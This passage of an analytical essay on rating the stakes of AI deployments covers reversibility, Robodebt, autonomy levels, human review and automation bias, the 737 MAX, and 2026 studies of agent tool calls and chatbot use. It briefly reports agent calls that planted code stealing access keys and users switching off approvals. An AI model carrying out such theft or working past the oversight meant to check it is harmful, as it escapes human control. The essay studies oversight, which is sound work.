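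But waiting is worth little if the agency learns nothing from it, and some faults appear only when real people act on a system's output. A small trial that the agency can undo may then be better than either waiting or switching completely. In Arrow and Fisher's example, only one of the choices is irreversible, but with a triage line, both waiting and switching can do irreversible harm. If a region has no medical advice at night, some people may die during the year that officials spend studying B.

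Information also has no value to someone who wouldn't act on it. Knight had a cheap warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its controls could stop bad orders from its other systems.

### Sent emails and slow traps

An assessment should consider severity as well as reversibility, because an action can be irreversible and still do little harm. Nobody can unsend an email once the recipient has read it, but most emails do no harm. A broken leg usually heals, yet it is much worse than an awkward email. A count of irreversible actions by AI agents is therefore a poor measure of the stakes unless it separates routine messages from those that ruin a reputation or reveal where a person is hiding.

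Steps that are each easy to reverse can also add up to a change that is very hard to reverse. Suppose B's operator lets its 40 nurses go, one a month, and could replace any one of them within a few weeks. If the local labour market can supply only two trained nurses a month, rebuilding the whole team would take 20 months. An assessor who checked each departure separately would still approve all 40. A better question is how long the operator would need to restore the team once the plan is complete, and the assessor should ask it again before the last few nurses leave.

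Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how we describe it, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When C pays a claimant her arrears, for example, she still doesn't get back the day she spent worrying. If we counted that lost day as irreversible harm, every failure would be irreversible, and the word couldn't distinguish one failure from another.

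To judge whether a harm can be undone, an assessor should ask only whether the things people have good reason to care about can be restored. A claimant who lost money can be repaid with different banknotes, because she has no reason to want the same ones back. If she lost her home, another flat of equal value may not be enough, because she has reason to want her own home, with its neighbours and its school. Reasonable people will disagree about some borderline cases, such as a missed funeral or a month of anxiety. The assessor should describe those cases in words, because just labelling them "reversible" would hide the disagreement.

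### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case because the government refunded the money, yet much of the harm remained. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated data matching to claim back welfare payments. The system used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

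Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The government would demand back some of the benefits she had been entitled to. She might have to find payslips from years earlier to prove the demand wrong.

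The debts were unlawful, and the reversal was impressive if judged only by the money. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. A settlement added A$112 million, or less than A$300 on average for each person who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

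The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, examined harm that the refunds couldn't undo. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". People described fear, shame and damage to their health. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and the Commission was confident that these weren't the only such deaths.

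Correction took years, although the fault was easy to find. The Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. In March 2017, a tribunal member ruled against one of the debts. The government didn't seek a second review within the tribunal, which would have led to a published decision, and it kept raising debts in the same way until November 2019. Refunds began only in 2020. The time to correct a failure therefore includes the time an institution takes to admit the mistake, which can be much longer than the time needed to change the software.

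Rating each kind of harm separately better shows whether a deployment's harm can be undone. An assessor in 2015 who considered only the money would have rated Robodebt as reversible, and the refunds would seem to confirm it, but a refund doesn't restore a broken relationship, lost health or a life. The welfare agency had reason to expect serious harm from a wrongful demand before it sent the first letter, because it already kept markers on the files of people it knew to be vulnerable.

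## How much the system decides, and whether anyone can intervene

Whether people can stop a failure before it hurts anyone depends on how the system works with them. Three properties are easy to confuse: *autonomy* is how far a system acts without direction, *authority* is what its permissions let it change, and *controllability* is the chance that someone notices a failure and prevents the harm in time. Car engineers already rate controllability in classes.

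Developers and operators set a system's autonomy when they configure it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts voice assistants such as Alexa, which ask for input at most steps, with coding agents that can complete many steps from one instruction. Operators set authority separately, by deciding which files, accounts and machines the system may change. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions the task requires, an established rule in computer security called least privilege.

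Any of the three properties can be high while another is low:

| System | Autonomy | Authority | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that does calculations unsupervised all day for a weekly report | High | Low | High, because someone reads the report before acting on it |
| An assistant that can pay a firm's bills but asks a clerk before each payment | Low | High | High, if the clerk checks the invoices |
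| A payroll program that prepares wages by itself and sends them three days later | High | High | High, because an accountant can cancel them within three days |
| A translation app that a doctor uses with a patient | Low | Low | Low, because neither of them knows both languages |

The translation app translates only when someone uses it and can't change anything. But if it turns "I'm allergic to penicillin" into "I've taken penicillin", neither the doctor nor the patient can notice the mistake.

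### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They argue that a developer can choose the level separately from how capable the agent is. To show this, they take one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, and describe how it would research the economic impact of generative AI at each level. Deployment C, the welfare system, could also work at any of the five:

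| Level | User's role | How C might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A caseworker picks each case and asks the model to summarise the file |
| 2 | Collaborator | The caseworker and the model share out the cases, and she can take over any of the model's |
| 3 | Consultant | The model handles the cases and asks for her views on difficult points |
| 4 | Approver | The model asks her only to sign off certain suspensions, or when it gets stuck |
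| 5 | Observer | The model suspends payments by itself, and she can only read the log or switch the whole system off |

Such scales go back to the ten levels Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

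The levels are useful for describing a design, but they have two gaps as a measure of criticality. First, they describe the user's role, and the user may not be the person at risk. C's claimants have no role at any level, even if a caseworker approves every suspension. Second, Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so a Level 4 system might get all its approvals from software.

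They recognise that a higher level needn't mean much more danger. A Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent if one careless approval from the user can let it do something harmful. Their proposed test for assigning levels has a similar limit. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to do its job, but not how often the helper would catch its mistakes.

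### Tools that read, reason and act

An AI agent's authority depends largely on its tools, the outside functions it can use. Stein classified 177,436 published tools by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it, or act by changing something outside the agent. Tools also differ in how general they are, as some of Stein's examples show:

| | Read | Reason | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Search for event tickets | Work through a biomedical question | Send cryptocurrency |
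| General purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

An agent that can only read or reason may still mislead its user, but someone else has to act on its output. Stein points out that agents were able to delete live databases and expose patient records because they had tools for irreversible actions. General-purpose action tools, whose share of use is growing, are the hardest to assess. An assessor can list what a payment tool does, but an agent that controls a mouse can do almost anything its user's account allows.

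Assessors should look at an agent's tools together. A tool for reading medical records can't publish them, and an email tool may have no access to them. An agent with both could send a patient's record to the wrong person.

A list of tools can also understate a system's influence. Deployment B, the triage line, needs no action tools because its callers carry out its advice. If most of them follow whatever advice it gives, B has nearly as much power over what happens as it would if it could dispatch ambulances. An assessor should therefore ask what people do because of the system's advice, as well as what its permissions let it change.

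### The military control categories

The Department of Defense decides how thoroughly engineers must check software based on how much control the software has and how severe an accident could be. The usual grid of severity and probability isn't enough because past data can't establish how likely a software function is to fail.

Engineers first put the software in one of five control categories. They then look up a criticality index, from 1 (most checking) to 5 (no checking), based on that category and the worst accident the software could contribute to.

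| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no assured way to detect a failure and intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
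| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

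At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They can leave out the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing. A programme that skips the index 1 work must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. The corresponding risk levels for indices 2, 3 and 4 are Serious, Medium and Low.

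The Department gives very little credit for human intervention when a failure could kill someone. Safeguards have time to work in Category 2 but not in Category 1, yet the index for a Catastrophic accident is 1 in both. It changes to 2, which is less critical, only when the software can't complete a dangerous command alone, or when several independent safeguards cover each hazard.

Category 2 fits B better than Category 4, because a caller with a heart attack must act immediately and could die if the advice is wrong. That puts B at index 1. B's operator might argue for Category 4, and therefore index 3, because B only gives advice and the caller decides what to do. C fits the table less well, because the categories concern control over hazardous equipment and C controls payments. If we treat payments like equipment and the loss of a home like a Critical accident, C is also at index 1 when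 it suspends payments without anyone checking.

These categories still need some adapting for AI. Engineers can't read a language model's parameters line by line as they can ordinary code, so they have to rely more on thorough testing. The categories also merge properties that someone assessing an AI deployment should record separately. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that a category reflects autonomy, authority and fault tolerance together. One Category 2 deployment might therefore need fewer permissions, while another needs a longer delay before its decisions take effect.

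### When a person in the loop lowers criticality

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways to include a person. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results.

These arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a caseworker in the loop, a claimant keeps her money until the caseworker approves the suspension, whereas with a caseworker on the loop, she loses it unless the caseworker steps in. If the caseworker is ill for a week, the first arrangement delays some correct suspensions and the second lets every wrong one take effect.

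If C requires a caseworker's approval instead of only having her watch, it becomes a different deployment and may deserve a lower criticality rating. But this is true only if she really makes the decision, and to do that she needs time, information, competence and the power to refuse.

Suppose C suggests 2,000 suspensions a week to five caseworkers, who each work 35 hours. They have just over five minutes for each case. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, they can check 350 cases and must decide the other 1,650 largely on trust.

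The caseworker also needs to see evidence that could prove the model wrong, such as the claimant's letters, and know enough about the rules to recognise an error. An explanation from the model isn't always a good substitute. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, though they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

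Even with all this, she may find it hard to refuse if approval takes one click and rejection takes a two-page form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An agency could also name a manager as responsible for C even though the manager doesn't understand it and can't change it. That would give investigators someone to blame but wouldn't help the claimants.

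### How often people follow wrong advice

Even experts can be poor at catching an AI system's errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested for this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

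| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The product was fictional, and a hospital would probably notice a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. But rarer errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to catch, because a long run of good advice gives people less reason to check.

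A newer experiment found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how 1,592 members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages seem to count all trials, including those with correct advice, so they aren't directly comparable with the radiologists' results.

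Since the results vary this much, an assessor can't apply one study's rate of human error to another deployment. Even the effect of time pressure is unclear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, suggests that it depends on the task. The experiments also show that rejecting the system's advice more often isn't enough to make a reviewer useful. A nurse who overrides B's correct advice to call an ambulance could kill the caller.

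*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they must record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. C's caseworkers could work this way, but each would have to read the whole file first, so C would save the agency much less time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when engineers rely on people to correct a system's errors without realistically testing whether they can. The software involved was conventional, not AI. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail.

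MCAS automatically moved the stabilizer when a single sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, even if that sensor was faulty. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major". This is the second of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and covers effects such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the emergency steps they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent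 with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to recognise. On a real flight, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

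On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew faced the full set of warnings. After several nose-down movements, they noticed the problem and switched off the stabilizer's electric motor. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day, with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and all 189 people on board died.

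In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest they later switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions hadn't adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. When it published its recommendations, the NTSB stressed that it hadn't analysed whether the pilots had acted well. Controllability is a probability, and a safety rating has to hold for the crews who actually fly the aircraft, including those who respond late or make a mistake. The first Lion Air crew's success is therefore not enough to show that the failure was controllable. Boeing also chose what information pilots would have, and according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee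 Report*, it rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

The "major" rating determined the safety requirements for the systems supporting MCAS, so optimism about the pilots also weakened those requirements. An assessor can avoid this by first rating the failure as if nobody corrects it. An operator that wants a lower rating because people will intervene should have to prove that they do so under realistic conditions.

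For C, the agency could put deliberately wrong suggestions in the caseworkers' normal queue and block any they approve, so that no claimant loses money. Staff would know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. Suppose the agency claims that its caseworkers miss fewer than one error in 100. If they missed exactly one in 100, they would catch all of 300 test errors only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The agency would need about 300 tests with no misses to support its claim with reasonable confidence. The result would apply only to errors like those in the test, and only at the workload staff had during it.

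### The case against approving every action

Making people approve everything an AI system does may seem pointless if they are unreliable reviewers. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and its user spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes a day, and 15 seconds is hardly enough to understand a complicated change. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve actions without thinking. The approvals then slow the system down and give the operator a false sense of security, which could lead the operator to neglect better safeguards.

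Human involvement can also make results worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may happen when the information is too complex for the user to follow. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, that gives some support for this concern. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial doesn't show that review is useless, because it used written cases rather than patients, and the doctors were using the model as an aid, not checking its answers before release.

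The objection is strong against approving every action, but weaker against approving only a few important ones. If only four of the agent's 400 daily actions are hard to undo, the user could spend five minutes on each. That would take 20 minutes instead of 100, and each important action would get 20 times as much attention. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important. It is safer for the operator to decide in advance which actions need approval, for example every payment or deletion.

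B's operator could similarly have nurses check B's advice only when it tells a caller to stay at home, because a missed heart attack could then be fatal. A caller whom B tells to ring an ambulance shouldn't have to wait for a nurse to agree, because the delay could kill her and a needless ambulance usually does less harm. If B tells 400 callers a day to stay at home and a nurse spends three minutes on each, the checks take 20 hours of nursing time a day. The operator may find that expensive, but it would be paying for checks on the calls where they could save a life.

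## What records of real use show about the stakes

Rating a real deployment is harder than rating an invented one, because somebody has to collect the facts instead of making them up. Three large studies from 2026 tried to estimate the stakes of AI use from records of what people and AI agents were doing. One counted actions by agents, another the tools that agents could use, and the third conversations with a chatbot. Their headline figures seem to conflict, mostly because they counted different things. Government lists and surveys cover far fewer cases but come much closer to counting whole deployments.

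### A million actions by agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running code, reading a file or sending a message. Anthropic drew the calls at random from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its Claude models. Claude then read each call in context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and classified it.

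| What Claude inferred about the call | Share of calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | 799,000 |
| A human was involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The work was software engineering | Nearly 50% | Just under 500,000 |
| The action was irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Anthropic calls these numbers reassuring, and they are for the typical action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. At the same rate, a company that handled a billion tool calls a month would have eight million irreversible actions a month.

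But the 0.8% is the share of actions rated irreversible, not the share that were dangerous. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and a rater might count suspending a welfare payment as reversible because an official can restart it.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no bad consequences. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

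| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

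The scores are only good for rough comparisons. Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading scored barely above sending meeting reminders, which seems too low if the money was real, but Anthropic can't tell whether the trades went through. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest calls, including the thefts of access keys, came from security tests.

#### Why a triage line would disappear

Sampling by tool call over-represents agents that make many calls. Suppose 100 software teams each run agents that make 10,000 tool calls a day, while Deployment B, the telephone triage line, looks up one medical protocol for each of its 1,000 callers. B then accounts for about 0.1% of the tool calls, although it is the only one of the 101 deployments likely to kill someone.

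B would probably not appear in the published results. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any cluster that too few customers contribute to, and B is only one customer. The rule is sensible, but it removes the kind of rare, specialised deployment that a safety regulator would most like to find. And if B gave its advice without using any tools, it would not have been in the sample to begin with.

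#### People who watch instead of approving

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex ones.

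Anthropic followed users over time in Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening, and it argues against laws that require approval of every action.

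That fits the case for requiring approval only for the few actions that matter. It is weaker evidence that users' monitoring works, because the study doesn't measure how many harmful errors they caught or missed. The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also points out that programmers can run code to see whether it works. A caseworker can't test a decision to suspend a payment that way.

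### What the tools would let agents do

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools that AI agents use, which anyone can download. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

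The increase came largely from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. This suggests that developers are giving agents much more authority than they did at the end of 2024. The increase is consistent with Anthropic's finding that irreversible actions are rare, because actions such as editing a file are usually easy to undo.

Download counts don't measure how often tools are used, however. Someone may install a tool and never use it, or install it once and run it a million times. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a tool that reads files and one that deletes them count equally if they are on the same server. On one of the two registries that supplied the figures, the top 1% of servers received 79% of downloads, so the rise in action tools may be due in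 large part to a few popular servers.

#### Borrowing the stakes from a job

Stein estimated the stakes by matching each action tool to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. In one of its surveys, workers report how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances. The database scores the answers from 0 to 100, and Stein counted scores above 75 as high-stakes and scores below 50 as low-stakes.

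Most action tools were for medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with far more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the general pattern. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

An advantage of using this existing data is that the workers answered without having AI in mind. But a tool can be much more or less critical than the job it helps with. Stein found that medical tools typically do work such as processing images, not authorising prescriptions, so a doctor's score would be too high for them. The score can also be too low. A tool that grades students in bulk appears among the low-stakes examples, although a wrong grade can lose someone a university place.

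The survey question also combines harm to people with harm to the employer, so a publicist whose mistakes embarrass her firm could score as high as a nurse whose mistakes injure patients. The scores are therefore better for choosing which sectors to examine than for rating individual deployments.

### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what people did with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The sample was 249,834 conversations from free and paid consumer accounts between 25 April and 9 May 2026, and excluded Anthropic's agents. Anthropic classified the conversations with a privacy tool that summarises and groups them, so the Stanford researchers saw only the grouped results.

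A language model judged each task by how hard its outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how large the consequences of a mistake would be. It then put the task in one of four tiers or marked it as not applicable.

| Tier | Typical example | Share of tasks with a tier | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's own team | 24% | 16% |
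| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |
| Not applicable | Casual chat | – | 34% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares, which are easy to misread. Shao and colleagues print the full sample size beside the four percentages, then add that 34% of conversations involved no actionable task. But the four percentages add up to 100%, so they can only describe the other 66% of conversations, or about 165,000. High-stakes tasks made up 12% of that 66%, or about 8% of all conversations.

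Another count in the same study supports this reading. A separate yes-or-no question about whether the task was high-stakes was answered yes for 19,447 conversations, or 7.8% of the full sample. If the 12% had referred to all conversations, this count should have been closer to 30,000.

#### High stakes for whom?

Shao and colleagues conclude that people bring consequential work to AI at surprising rates. That seems right, but their consequential tasks include some that few people would call safety-critical. One of their worked examples is a school presentation about the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar, which qualifies because other people will see it, the subject is sensitive and it may affect the student's grade.

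The tiers are also a poor guide to bodily harm. The instructions describe a high-stakes task as one that is irreversible or has "major public, financial, or legal impact". Their examples include regulatory filings and software releases that affect thousands of users, but nothing medical. A private task that affects only the user counts towards the lowest tier, so a question about one's own chest pain, which is private and affects mainly the person asking, could be placed there.

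Her question might not receive a tier at all. The instructions tell the model to mark "pure Q&A with no deliverable" as not applicable, so some of the 34% may be people asking whether to see a doctor. This could help to explain why personal health and lifestyle ranked near the bottom of the nine subject areas in average criticality, below software development and creative content. Legal and financial guidance came first, with about 24% of its conversations in the high-stakes tier. (An average of tiers is itself a doubtful way to combine ratings.)

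The true share of safety-critical use could be higher or lower than 8%. That figure includes contracts whose failure would only cost a company money, and it may omit medical questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

#### What people did with the answers

The study is more informative about how carefully people treat important work. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral tasks. The share of people who seemed to use the output without changes or follow-up questions fell from 21% in the lowest-stakes tier to 13% in the highest.

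Even 13% of the high-stakes conversations is about 2,600 in a two-week sample. Shao and colleagues note that some of those users may have checked the text after closing the chat. But they also found that people reworked the output in only 52% of high-stakes tasks, compared with 60% of consequential ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose to 21%. Users who ask for an explanation may be taking care before signing a contract, or they may not know enough to find a mistake.

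### Why 0.8% and 12% can both be right

A study that counts tool calls can find a much smaller share of serious use than one that counts tasks, even when both examine the same work. This could explain why Anthropic's headline findings seem to show hardly any serious use and the Stanford researchers' seem to show a great deal. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to prepare a contract and send it to a client. The agent makes 124 tool calls to read old contracts and edit a draft, then one more to send the result. If every agent worked like this, only 0.8% of tool calls would be irreversible, but 100% of tasks would end in an irreversible act.

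The two studies also rated different actors. If the lawyer asks a chatbot to draft the contract and then sends it herself, the AI has done nothing irreversible, since she could have deleted the draft instead. Shao and colleagues would still put the conversation in the top tier, because they rate what the human is trying to do. For a deployment like B, which only gives advice, it is better to rate the human's task.

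The users also differed. Anthropic's tool calls came from companies that had built agents, and nearly half of the calls were for software. The conversations came from people using a consumer chatbot, and many were about careers, health, money and homework. The 0.8% is based only on irreversibility, while the 12% also depends on who sees the result and how much a mistake would matter.

The figures for tool calls and conversations can't be used to correct each other. A regulator should start with tool calls to study what agents do without a person in between, and with conversations to study advice. Neither figure shows how many deployments there are, because a single deployment can produce ten conversations or ten million.

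### How far to trust the labels

All three studies had to use a language model for classification, because people can't read a million tool calls. The reliability of their results depends on how well the researchers checked the model's classifications.

Stein did the most open checking. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classified random samples without seeing the model's answers.

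| Label | How often people agreed with the model | Agreement score (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool reads, reasons or acts | 81% | 0.7 |
| Which area of work a server belongs to | 78% | 0.32 |
| Whether a server is general-purpose or narrow | 72% | 0.3 |

The rise in action tools is measured with the most reliable of these labels. The estimate of stakes is less reliable because it depends on matching each tool to an occupation. The 78% agreement on occupations can overstate how reliable that matching is, since two-thirds of tools are for software and two people who answered "software" nearly every time would often agree without judging anything. The agreement score is much lower because it is corrected for this. It is about the same as the score for the two people who rated the severity of AI incidents for the MIT tracker.

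The Stanford prompts had much less testing. For each measure, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared their labels with those from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first. They then rewrote the prompts until the labels matched every time on the conversations they had sampled.

Getting ten out of ten right would be weak evidence of accuracy even on fresh conversations. A model that was right only 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 tries, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Here the researchers had adjusted the prompts to fit the same ten answers, so the score provides very little evidence of how accurate the model is on other conversations.

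The researchers also ran the prompts on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to see whether the labels were well spread across the categories. This check would catch a prompt that labeled everything "operational", but not one that assigned tiers at random, because random labels would be spread almost evenly. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't check any labels against the Claude.ai conversations themselves, and they say they expect some misclassifications.

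The 12% closely matches the separate count of 19,447, but both came from prompting a model with nearly the same question. If the model misclassified what counts as "high-stakes", both figures could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is accurate.

Rare categories need the most accurate labels. If Anthropic's classifier wrongly marked just 0.5% of the reversible tool calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 irreversible calls it reported would be false alarms. If it instead missed half of the truly irreversible calls, the real number would be about 16,000. Anthropic says it validated its labels against internal data where possible, but even 99% overall accuracy wouldn't rule out either error.

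All three studies also used Claude models. Stein classified tools with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Stanford team tuned its prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic used Claude to judge calls made by Claude. If these models all misjudge something, such as how much harm a wrongly stopped payment can do, the error would affect all three studies' results.

The studies are still useful. Their large patterns, such as software's dominance among agents and the concentration of high-stakes conversations in law and finance, would probably hold even if a fair number of cases were mislabelled, though the exact shares in the top categories might not. Researchers could check those shares by having people who know the field do blind ratings of a few hundred conversations that users had agreed to share, with extra cases from the top tier.

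### High-impact AI in the US government

A list of uses is more useful for this kind of assessment than a sample of conversations. Most US federal agencies must publish such a list every year. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, they must also say which uses are "high-impact".

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on any of the following:

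- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar things
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

This definition depends on how a model is used, so the model's price and the size of its developer don't matter. If federal agencies ran the three invented deployments, B would be high-impact because it affects health, and C because it affects access to government services, even though C's model is free. A would almost certainly not be high-impact.

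An agency must test a system labeled high-impact before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. These protections are useful, but they give the agency a reason to avoid the label. It could argue that C only makes suggestions and that the caseworker's judgment is the principal basis for each suspension. That would be hard to believe when caseworkers have five minutes for each case, but the inventory wouldn't show how long they have.

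In the consolidated inventory for 2024, agencies listed a little over 2,100 AI uses and marked about 350 of them, roughly one in six, as affecting rights or safety. Those two labels came from an earlier memorandum, and "high-impact" replaced them the following year, so the one-in-six figure only roughly indicates how many uses the new definition covers.

The one-in-six figure is a share of uses, so a system that helps to sort a few hundred applications counts as much as one that affects millions of veterans. The label is also only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a system that could delay a loan from one that could misdiagnose a cancer. The public inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it wouldn't include an AI system for choosing military targets, which is one of the clearest examples of a safety-critical deployment.

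### How British financial firms rate their systems

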